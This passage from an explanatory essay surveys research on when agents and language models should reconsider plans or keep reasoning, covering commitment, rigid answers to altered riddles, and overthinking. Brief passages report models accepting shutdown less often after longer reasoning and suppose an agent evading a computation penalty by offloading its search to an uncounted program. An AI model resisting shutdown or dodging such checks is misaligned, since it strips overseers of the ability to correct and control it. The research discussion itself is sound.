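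A rough overall score might do better. Dividing points by distance takes almost no computation and picks out the 14-point hole. Cariani's objection to comparing overall desirability applies to a full calculation, and he himself suggests that an agent could use a quick, rough model of its own preferences in the trigger.

Another danger is that an important change won't affect any of the determinants that take little computation to check, so the agent carries on as before. Cariani accepts this as part of what makes plans stable, but it is also how saving computation makes an agent rigid. Nobody has shown how often this would happen, and Cariani says researchers still need to compare his proposal with the alternatives in simulations.

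An agent can also choose what to watch by looking at its plan. In a method by Manuela Veloso and colleagues, described by Schut and Wooldridge, the agent monitors the features of the world that its plan depends on and treats a change in any of them as a reason to replan. A simple example is checking that the target still exists. Schut and Wooldridge object that identifying these features depends heavily on the domain. Still, this seems the best place for a designer to start, given how much Kinny and Georgeff's agents gained from a single check of this kind. It also suits an agent whose judgement may be faulty, as KataGo's was, because checking that the target still exists doesn't rely on that judgement.

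### Learning when to switch

A designer doesn't have to write the trigger for reconsidering a plan by hand. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns multi-step skills called options, such as walking to the end of a corridor. Each option has a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. Typically, the agent chooses an option, follows it until it stops, and then chooses again.

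*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, explains how sticking with an option for several steps saves computation. If choosing an option takes 10 units of computation and the option lasts 20 steps, that averages half a unit per step. If the option lasts only two steps, the average is 5 units. But the agent can't change course until the option stops, even if it reaches situations where the option works badly.

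An agent that learns its own stopping rules tends to lose this saving. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) reports that the chance of stopping at each step quickly rose to as much as 100%, so every option lasted a single step. This makes sense if thinking carries no penalty, because an agent that stops can always choose the same option again.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty, η, whenever the agent stops one option to choose another. The agent then learns, roughly, to stop only where a new choice improves its expected reward by more than η. In tests with penalties from 0 to 0.03, the chance of stopping fell quickly as the penalty rose. In one environment, the trained agent kept to each option for a long time and stopped at certain intersections, where it had a choice of direction.

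The right penalty depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose switching at an intersection improves the expected reward by 0.05. With a penalty η of 0.03, the agent learns to switch there. If all the rewards were half as large, the improvement would be 0.025, which is less than the penalty, and the agent would learn to go straight on. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one that the agent learns separately for each situation and option.

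A learned stopping rule is still a cached policy, so it can go out of date. An agent that has learned to reconsider only at intersections may keep walking towards a new barrier in the middle of a corridor, unless it met something similar in training.

### Commitment when thinking is free

If deliberation took no time or energy, an agent wouldn't need a filter to save computation. But it would still have Bratman's other reason for planning, which is that plans help people coordinate with others and coordinate their own actions over time. He is more willing to arrange lunch with people who don't readily change their plans. It is also easier to justify the early sacrifices of writing a book if you can rely on yourself not to treat all new information as a reason to give up.

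An agent can do better by keeping an appointment even if a better offer comes up on most days. Suppose robots A and B can meet at noon to exchange parcels, which is worth 10 to each of them. A robot that turns up alone loses 4. On 80% of days, B gets a chance to do something else worth 11. If B always takes the better offer, A can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 from turning up, so it stops coming. B then averages 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 a day. If B always keeps the appointment, it gets 10 a day.

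What should B do on a day when it can plainly see that the other offer is better? The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow a rule for the sake of its good results when breaking it would have better ones. Bratman largely agrees. He thinks habits of not reconsidering are reasonable when the case is unclear, but an agent that clearly sees it would do better to change its plan should do so, unless it has a reason to distrust its own judgement.

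The philosopher Edward McClennen disagrees, and uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to show why. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether you are capable of carrying out the plan. If you pass, you get the money in the morning. By the afternoon you have no reason to drink, because you either have the money already or never will. So if you would reconsider at that point, you fail the test. McClennen recommends "resolute choice", which means forming a plan and sticking to it, even when that means drinking the toxin.

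Bratman rejects this advice for people who reflect on what they do, but he suspects it may be right for some machines. A designer only has to decide which policy will have the best long-run results and build it in. The machine can then follow the policy without having to conclude each afternoon that drinking is a good idea.

A commitment can also protect an agent whose judgement is likely to fail when it has to act. The philosopher Richard Holton explains people's resolutions this way in his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. Temptation can change what a smoker thinks is best, so a smoker who has resolved to quit will probably abandon the resolution if they reconsider it while craving a cigarette. Thinking for longer doesn't help if the craving distorts their reasoning.

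Someone may deliberately distort an artificial agent's judgement by giving it clever arguments. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mostly on judgement rather than rules, but includes a few fixed constraints. It says Claude should keep to them even when an argument for crossing one seems compelling, and that a constraint might occasionally be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows why refusing to reconsider a constraint can be sensible. Suppose an agent hears 1,000 arguments for doing something forbidden, and only one is sound. If it recognises 99% of the unsound ones, it will still accept about ten. An agent that refuses to reconsider will be wrong only once. Refusing is better if the forbidden act does serious, irreversible harm. It is worse if sound exceptions are common, or if refusing in the one sound case would do more harm than the ten mistakes.

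In bargaining, an agent can gain by visibly committing to a demand. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. If one visibly commits to demanding 70, the other does best to accept 30. An agent known for thinking carefully about its opponent's position may therefore invite such a demand, because opponents expect it to give in.

This gives each agent a reason to commit first, possibly before it has thought about what the other will do. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the problem of commitment races. If both agents rush to commit to 70, they both get nothing, although a little more thought would have shown each the danger. Faster thinking doesn't obviously solve this, because committing can still be quicker than working out whether the commitment is wise.

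Safety researchers have also considered making an agent think less than would be best for its goal. Penalising thinking is meant to make the agent milder, so that it settles for an ordinary way of doing its task instead of searching for an extreme one. For example, a program that tries to increase a shop's sales might soon think of a clearer website, but find an effective way to mislead customers only after a long search. With a high enough penalty, it would stop searching once it had thought of the website.

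A penalty on computation relies on harmful plans being harder to find than harmless ones, but some harmful plans are obvious. The agent might also avoid the penalty by handing the search to another program whose computation nobody counts. The penalty discourages every kind of thinking, including checks for side effects. Dennett's robot R1, for example, thought very little, and when it pulled its battery out of the room, it brought the bomb out too.

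## Fixed habits of reasoning in language models

A language model usually has no separate trigger for dropping a familiar approach, so whether it detects that the approach no longer fits depends on what it learned in training. Its training text contains many well-known puzzles with their solutions, so researchers can test it for rigidity by changing a puzzle to make the usual answer wrong. The change appears in the question, so the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

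### Riddles without the trick

An old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday. The new version has a straightforward answer, because Monday is three days after Friday, but a model that has learned the original riddle may still say that Friday is a horse.

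Researchers collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people answered 50.5% of the real riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had treated the question as a trick question.

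To find out how many riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
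| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The better a model knew the wording of a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer an altered version correctly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered versions correctly. Evidently, a model can memorise a riddle without repeating the original answer when the riddle changes.

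None of the models used extended reasoning in this test, and each was told to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show how models answer when they have little opportunity to deliberate.

### Altered problems and long reasoning

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that models that reason at length often did worse than ordinary ones on altered versions of familiar problems. They used 164 altered problems, 84 from mathematics tests and 80 from well-known puzzles. One puzzle is based on the Fibonacci problem, in which pairs of rabbits keep producing new pairs. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth.

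A model could also fail such a problem because it overlooked the new condition. Jang and colleagues therefore had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether it took the condition into account, and they excluded the attempts that didn't from the score. For example, a model that took the condition into account in 80 of 100 attempts and got 40 of those right would score 50%.

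The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49.2% on this measure for altered problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model it was paired with, scored 59.1%. Both wrote out their steps, as every model was instructed to do, but only QwQ had been trained for long reasoning.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the margins of error overlap and the measure doesn't account for how often a model notices the condition. On the altered puzzles, QwQ scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on the measure (39% against 41%), but it noticed the condition in more attempts (98% against 73%) and solved more of the puzzles overall (38% against 30%).

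Models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off allow a better comparison. The harm from switching it on varied a great deal from model to model. Qwen3-235B's score on the altered AIME problems fell from 43% to 21%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4 points on the same problems and 20 on the puzzles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 6 points on the AIME problems and almost nothing on the puzzles.

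Jang and colleagues also measured how much the models' reasoning resembled the familiar solution. They split each attempt into paragraphs and compared each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems, using a program that converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers. They counted a paragraph as contaminated if it was closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were contaminated, then fell sharply. When reasoning models got a problem wrong, contamination increased as the text went on, but ordinary models showed no consistent pattern.

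A likely reason is that each new token depends on the text so far, so after several paragraphs about growing rabbit populations, the most natural continuation is more text about them. The measure doesn't prove this explanation, because an attempt that was heading for the usual answer from the start would also come to resemble the usual solution.

Cutting the reasoning short gives some further support. When the researchers made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to 54%. But its score on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%, so a tight limit is a poor remedy for a model that has to solve both kinds of problem.

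The same kind of error appears in medicine. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions meant to produce the effect Luchins found with his water jars. In one, a patient is taking a drug that prevents blood clots, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 52% and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 50%, so training for long reasoning made little difference. Another reasoning model, o1, was given a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb and proposed measuring it on the forehead, which isn't possible.

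### Newer models with reasoning switched on

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In most newer tests, reasoning helps, but some of the old errors remain.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a player picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it. The player should then switch to the remaining door. In the altered version the player should not switch, but several models still said to switch. Across the altered problems, models without an active chain of thought, such as Grok 4 and GLM 5, did worst.

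*BrainBench* (2026) sorts trick questions by type. Claude Opus with extended reasoning got the best score, 87%, on questions that invite a default assumption. But GPT-5.4 with reasoning got the worst score, 47%, on questions involving negations and exceptions, where the much older GPT-4o Mini scored 73%. The scores differ by multiples of about 7 points, which suggests each type has few questions, so a single ranking like this could be due to chance.

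Reasoning may help language models least when the intuitive answer is wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models to judge the effects of real policies. Written reasoning multiplied the odds of a right answer by 17.3 in the baseline cases, but only by 4.8 in cases where the true effect was counter-intuitive. A model that would otherwise be right half the time would then be right about 95% of the time in baseline cases and 83% in counter-intuitive ones.

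*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found that reasoning greatly improved accuracy on nested sentences, such as "The dog the cat chased barked". The cat does the chasing here, but a reader who relies on what usually happens will assume the dog does. On hard questions about the most complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the sentence described something plausible, and from 15.6% to 60.8% when it didn't. Because the gains are nearly equal, reasoning seems to have helped mainly with following the grammar. If it had mainly stopped Claude from relying on what usually happens, accuracy should have risen much more on the implausible sentences.

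*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often keep writing out their reasoning after the user has switched it off, especially when the question allows an open-ended answer. Comparing a model with reasoning on and off can then understate the benefit of reasoning, because the model reasons in both conditions.

### Long reasoning about a single candidate

A model can write a long chain of thought and still consider only one reading of a question. For example, it might fill several pages by assuming at the start that the rabbit puzzle is about growth, calculating twelve months of growth and then checking the arithmetic twice. A model that writes "Is there a trick? Friday to Monday is three days, so no" has compared two readings in one line.

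*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* calls the long version "slow talking". According to the paper, the first step of the chain tends to follow the same intuition that produces the error, and later steps only partly correct it. Checking the arithmetic can't help if the model chose the wrong calculation.

However, the reasoning model in Jang and colleagues' rabbit example considered the literal reading and rejected it. By Sourbut's definition it deliberated, but it judged the candidates badly. Getting such a model to produce more candidates wouldn't be enough, because it had already produced the right one.

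Training may explain why models settle on one approach so early. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, point out that training examples usually show a single successful solution and don't say why the solver chose it over the alternatives. They tested the effect with chains of sums such as this one:

n = 10, m = n + 12, k = m + 3, l = n + 19, j = l + 17, x = j + 2. What is x?

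Someone who works forward from n has to choose between m and l, and can't tell from either sum which one leads to x. Working backward from x avoids this choice because there is only one path, through j and l to n, which gives 48.

The researchers trained small models on solutions written either forward or backward, and measured how often at least one of several attempts was right. Models trained on backward solutions quickly became almost perfect. Models trained on forward solutions kept improving on single attempts, but their success rate over many attempts rose and then fell. By the end of training, these forward models were highly confident about which way to go, even when they were wrong.

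A model can become more accurate on one attempt while losing its ability to find alternatives. Suppose each problem has two possible routes, only one of which works, and a model picks between them at random on each attempt. It is right half the time on one attempt and has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five. After training, it always takes the same route on a given problem and is right on 60% of problems. Its accuracy on one attempt has improved, but its chance of being right at least once in five has fallen to 60%, because every attempt at a problem gives the same result.

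### Other explanations for the errors

The errors might come from memorisation, from a reasonable distrust of odd questions or from badly written test items.

Memorisation clearly contributes to the errors on riddles, which is consistent with rigidity because a memorised answer is itself a cached response. But memorisation can't explain every error. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* found no significant relationship between a study's citation count and whether models predicted its result correctly. One of the most cited studies found that parents picked up their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced fines. Models got this right only 39% of the time. They would have been correct if they had simply recalled the result, so a general expectation about fines seems to have outweighed it.

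A model may have good reason to treat a small change to a famous puzzle as a mistake. If nine out of ten near-copies of the puzzle contained typing errors, a model that answered the original would give most users what they wanted. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that looking for tricks is rational when nearly all riddles have them, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the riddle in front of them needs one. Like the delivery robot's main-road rule, the habit can be sensible overall and still produce a rigid answer in a particular case.

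Jang and colleagues tested the effect of distrust by adding hints to the problems, such as a statement that they contained no typos. Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the hint. These scores are still below the 54% it reached when its reasoning was cut short, although the margins of error are wide. Distrust therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but probably not all.

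Ambiguous questions are harder to rule out as a cause of the models' errors. One altered riddle asks what belongs to you but no one else uses, which could be a toothbrush or many other things. Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternative answers that made sense, including a horse called Sunday in their version of the cowboy riddle, but the models still did much worse on the altered riddles. People got 80.5% right, which also suggests that most of the questions were clear.

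*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 25 puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. To reduce ambiguity while writing the test, the researchers reworded any puzzle to which a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer. Leading models were still nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions. Prompting them to think in a structured way helped but didn't close the gap.

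The case is weaker for the medical questions. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of those 20 and consistently wrong on 40%. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have made its answers inconsistent. But if the answer key were wrong, a model that always gave the right answer would also be marked consistently wrong.

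Ambiguity may also have lowered scores on Jang and colleagues' puzzles. After later researchers removed ambiguous items, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 73% of the rest, while the much larger Qwen3-32B had solved only 37% of the full set with reasoning on. The smaller model is also newer, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from removing those items.

### Helping a model change course

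The researchers who removed the ambiguous items were Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*. They use "cognitive inertia" for two failures: carrying on after reaching an answer, and sticking to a familiar approach that doesn't fit. Their remedy is a reconsideration trigger that works while the model is reasoning:

1. A program measures how much the model's activations change from one token to the next and looks for unusually large changes.
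2. It checks whether the change reverses the direction of the previous one.
3. If so, it compares the activations with those at earlier reversals. A close match suggests that the reasoning is going in circles.
4. It then inserts a sentence into the chain of thought. If the reasoning is going in circles, the sentence points this out. Otherwise, it announces a change of direction and prompts the model to check that against the question.

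On altered mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.1% to 54.6% and shortened its reasoning by about 14%. The 4-billion-parameter model gained about 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The larger model still reached 53.8% when the two sentences were swapped so that it always got the wrong one, so the interruption may matter more than the diagnosis.

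Lee and colleagues also tried stopping the reasoning at one of these large changes if the model was more than 90% confident of its next token, but the larger model's accuracy fell to 33.1%. Like KataGo's estimates, this confidence was a poor guide to whether further thinking was worthwhile. The trigger itself can't act if the model finishes before a large change occurs, and it sometimes sends the model in another wrong direction.

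Developers can also try to preserve alternative ways of reasoning during training. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with half the solutions in words and half in computer code. The models kept most of their variety when every problem came with both kinds of solution, but lost much more of it when each problem came with only one, even though the overall mix was the same. In the chains of sums, adding a short reason for each choice of path also prevented the loss.

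The alternatives were still in the models after the loss, and the researchers recovered many of them by making a model start its answer with different words, chosen from the eight it rated most likely. The first word can also affect whether a model checks its work. When asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, which is 12 rather than the familiar 9, reasoning models tended to go straight to an answer. Starting their answers with a word like "Okay", which usually leads to more checking, improved performance on such questions by up to 60%. On simple questions about capital cities, the models checked too much by default and did better with a more direct opening. Superficial cues seem to determine how the models reason.

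## How long a language model should think

A model that double-checks the name of a capital city but not a sum in base 7 is using its computation on the wrong question. Developers can change both how much a trained model computes before it answers and what that computation is for. Some methods give the model more candidate answers to compare, while others only lengthen its reasoning about one.

### Ways to spend more computation

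The simplest method is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, which may only add detail to its first approach.

A program can run the model several times on the same question, though the attempts may all reach the same answer. It can then take the most common answer, which is called self-consistency, or pass the attempts to a checker, such as a set of software tests or a model trained to find errors. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among five attempts will be right only 32% of the time, because voting favours the more common answer. A perfect checker would raise the success rate to 92%, the chance that at least one of the five attempts is right.

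A program can also search over the steps of a solution. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several next steps and evaluates them before continuing. The computation grows quickly because every step adds candidates. With three proposals at each of four steps, a program generates 12 proposals if it keeps only the best one each time, and 120 if it follows up all of them. Sethi (2026) points out in *Don't Overthink It* that these methods also need a strong model to do the evaluating.

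Finally, an agent can act and look at the result. A model repairing a program may have two theories about an error. It could reason about them for thousands of tokens, or it could run a test that rules one out. The test brings in new information, which a longer chain of thought or another attempt can't do.

### Whether longer reasoning loses correct answers

Researchers use "overthinking" for at least three problems: wasting computation on an easy question, abandoning a correct answer, and reasoning about the world when the agent could observe it instead. "Underthinking" means stopping before reasoning enough or gathering enough evidence.

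In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for abandoned answers in two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. They gave each model exact budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. If the model was about to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and they made it answer when the budget ran out. The table shows how a version of DeepSeek-R1 did on 60 AIME problems.

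| Thinking budget (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Raising the budget from 2,000 tokens to 8,000 gained 16 points, and doubling it to 16,000 gained only one more. The best budget also depended on difficulty. On another set of mathematics problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

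The researchers then read 80 cases in which the model had gone from a correct answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. For example, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then raised the possibility that it had counted some twice and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 its output had degraded.

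The returns clearly diminish, but the decline at the end is doubtful. A drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60, which is hard to explain if the model ran once per problem with no randomness, as the paper describes. The paper's totals of lost answers don't match their description either. They are meant to count every loss between a starting budget and 16,000 tokens, so they should shrink as the starting budget rises, but they grow from 31 to 83.

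Forcing a model to continue after it tries to stop is also different from letting it finish in its own time. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) studied the second case in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They found 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 would have answered correctly if stopped, then ran four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

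The model could even recover from a misleading hint. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the chain stating that a wrong answer was correct. The model was right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94% of the time when it could continue, almost the same as without the hint.

Whether a model should stop thinking depends on both the probability that its current answer is right and the probability that its final answer will be. Suppose a chain of thought has a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. Stopping early raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points if the current answer has a 75% chance of being right, but lowers it by 25 points if the current answer has only a 25% chance.

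The same study explains that accuracy can appear to fall as chains get longer because correct chains finish and drop out of the average. Suppose four chains are running and three currently have the right answer, for an accuracy of 75%. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the two still running is 50%, although no answer has changed. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but removing the finished chains, which were mostly correct, lowered the average by 24.4 points.

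This effect doesn't explain the table above, because Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested every problem at every budget. It could explain the result of their check on naturally long chains, where accuracy fell from 54.2% for chains of 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% for chains of 12,000–16,000. Harder problems tend to produce longer chains, so the length itself may not have lowered accuracy.

Stopping early seems to offer little gain in accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated that stopping every chain at the best moment, which requires knowing the right answers, would raise accuracy by 1.8 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one, and save 39% of the tokens. None of the rules they tried that didn't require the answers improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, but the newest model in the study, Qwen3.5-2B from 2026, abandoned a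 correct answer in only 1.9% of chains, and accuracy among its unfinished chains rose.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

Larger losses appear on tasks designed to mislead. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" tests, they asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. In the "natural" tests, they let the models choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter chains with the longer ones.

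One task is to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a question padded with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always 2. Another is a logic puzzle in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Mostly stable | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, in the natural tests only |
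| Counting, with irrelevant code (controlled) | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | Little change |
| Logic grids (natural) | Fell | Fell | Fell the most |

In its reasoning on the counting questions, Claude often reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. o3 mostly ignored the distractions but had trouble with questions worded like famous puzzles. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models tended to recognise the birthday paradox and start calculating. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because they hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle. Models show the same rigidity on altered riddles, but here reasoning lets them take the familiar method further.

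A third task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing the model 16 other students with their grades largely corrected this.

Longer reasoning can also change how a model answers questions about itself. When asked whether it would mind being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 gave answers accepting shutdown 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. For o3 the figure rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. These results are weak evidence about how a model would act, because the questions were multiple-choice and Claude often added that the preference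 might not be real. They do show that a safety test using only short reasoning can miss changes that appear with longer reasoning.

The natural tests can't establish that length causes errors, because a chain that runs into a contradiction tends to be both longer and more likely to reach a wrong answer. The controlled results for Claude are better evidence because the researchers changed the length themselves. Longer reasoning did no harm on ordinary arithmetic tests, so these failures may be uncommon outside tasks built to produce them. The developers have also replaced all the models in the table, and the percentages may not hold for the newer models.

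### Thinking in place of acting

An agent can spend time predicting the result of a test that it could just run. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. They describe agents that planned at length and did little, agents that issued a series of actions that depended on one another without waiting for results, and agents that gave up or declared success because of their own predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 3,908 attempts, without being told which had succeeded, and scored each from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed these habits. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and ordinary models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer problems.

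The overthinking score doesn't measure how much a model thinks. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 reasoned more before each action but scored slightly lower for overthinking (2.4) than it did with low effort (2.8). It also solved more of the problems with high effort, 29.1% compared with 21.0%. The score may partly reflect failure, too, since an agent that is stuck has more reason to plan at length or give up.

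Cuadron and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several short ones. They ran o1 at low effort two or three times on each problem and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. Two attempts solved 27.3% of the problems for 57% of the price of one high-effort attempt, and three solved 30.3% for 86% of that price. Making several short attempts therefore worked about as well as making one long one. These prices exclude the cost of the model that reads and scores every attempt.

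Changing the format made a bigger difference than either. When o1 could call tools through a built-in function instead of writing its actions as text, it solved 47.7% of the problems at high effort, and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The same change raised its score on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%, so the format may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, some of what looked like a flaw in o1's reasoning came from how the researchers had connected it to its tools, so results from that set-up are a poor guide to current agents with built-in tool calls.

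How often an agent should plan is a separate question from how long it should think each time. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and find its way through partly hidden networks. The model planned at every step, at regular intervals, or never, and did best at intermediate intervals in both environments.

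In the Tileworld experiments, agents that replanned at every step did badly when planning was slow, because the world changed while they thought. Crafter waits for the agent, and constant planning still did harm. Paglieri and colleagues explain this by including instability in the cost of a plan:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

C_tokens is the computation, C_latency is the delay, and C_noise is the harm done by changing course too often. For example, an agent that keeps switching between plans to fetch wood and stone can walk back and forth without collecting either. In the hidden networks, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path the most.

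Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, since it usually planned always or never. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose when to plan. It first imitated games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained larger model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, an agent that was free to plan did worse than one that never planned.

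Agents can also write a lot while reasoning too little. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) gave small models questions from GAIA, which often require searching for information. Phi-4-reasoning wrote the longest answers and got 11.5% right, while Qwen3.5-4B took about a third of the time and got 12.1%. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, classed 62% of Phi's attempts as under-reasoned. A separate model made all the tool calls, about one per question, so Phi couldn't get missing facts by reasoning longer. Phi also hit the limit of 4,096 tokens on all but one of the 165 questions, and it may have failed some of them because it ran out of room to answer.

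### Signals for when to think

Every method of controlling how long a model thinks relies on some signal that more thought is needed. The hardest case is a problem that looks easy but isn't, because the signal usually depends on how the problem looks. For example, the habitual answer to 6 + 3 is 9, but in base 7 the correct answer is 12.

| Method | Signal | What the signal costs | How it fails on the sum |
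|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | None | Nothing | The model answers 9 with most of the budget unused |
| Router between a fast and a slow model | Features of the question | A quick classification before answering | A short sum goes to the fast model |
| Effort setting | A person's choice, and often the model's own impression of the question | Almost nothing | At low effort, the model answers without thinking |
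| Length penalty in training | Correct answers, minus a charge for each token | Extra training | The model has learned that short sums need no working |
| Rational metareasoning | How much the reasoning helped on similar training questions | Extra training, with several chains per question | The question resembles sums where reasoning didn't help |
| Agreement between samples | Whether repeated answers match | At least one extra run | Every sample gives 9 |

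A model with a fixed budget could catch the error if the budget also set a minimum, as when researchers add "Wait" to a chain of thought to prolong it. But the model would then have to keep checking its answer to every easy question too.

Paglieri and colleagues used a length penalty on planning tokens. When they raised it, their agents planned less without much loss in score. They suggest that the agents had begun to plan without writing anything down, so part of their deliberation had become a cached policy. Planning this way saves tokens, but a person can no longer read the plan or replace it. With human-written plans, the trained agent found diamonds in Crafter, which it never did on its own.

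A plain length penalty charges the same for a token that changes the answer as for one that repeats it. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, instead used a reward modelled on the value of computation:

R = log π(y|x, z) − log π(y|x) − γ l(z)

Here x is the question, y is the right answer and z is the chain of thought. π(y|x, z) is the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing the chain, and π(y|x) is the probability without it. The length of the chain in tokens is l(z), and γ is the penalty for each token.

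Suppose a chain has 100 tokens and γ is 0.005, so the length penalty is 0.5. If the chain raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%, the first two terms come to 2.2 and the reward is 1.7. If it raises the probability from 90% to 99%, those terms come to only 0.1 and the reward is −0.4. Training therefore encourages the model to write the chain in the first case and skip it in the second.

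This reward handles deceptive problems well during training. If the model is confidently wrong and a chain of reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 60%, the reward is 3.6. But calculating the reward requires the right answer, which the model doesn't have when someone uses it. At that point it must guess from the question whether reasoning will help, and its training examples limit how accurate that guess can be.

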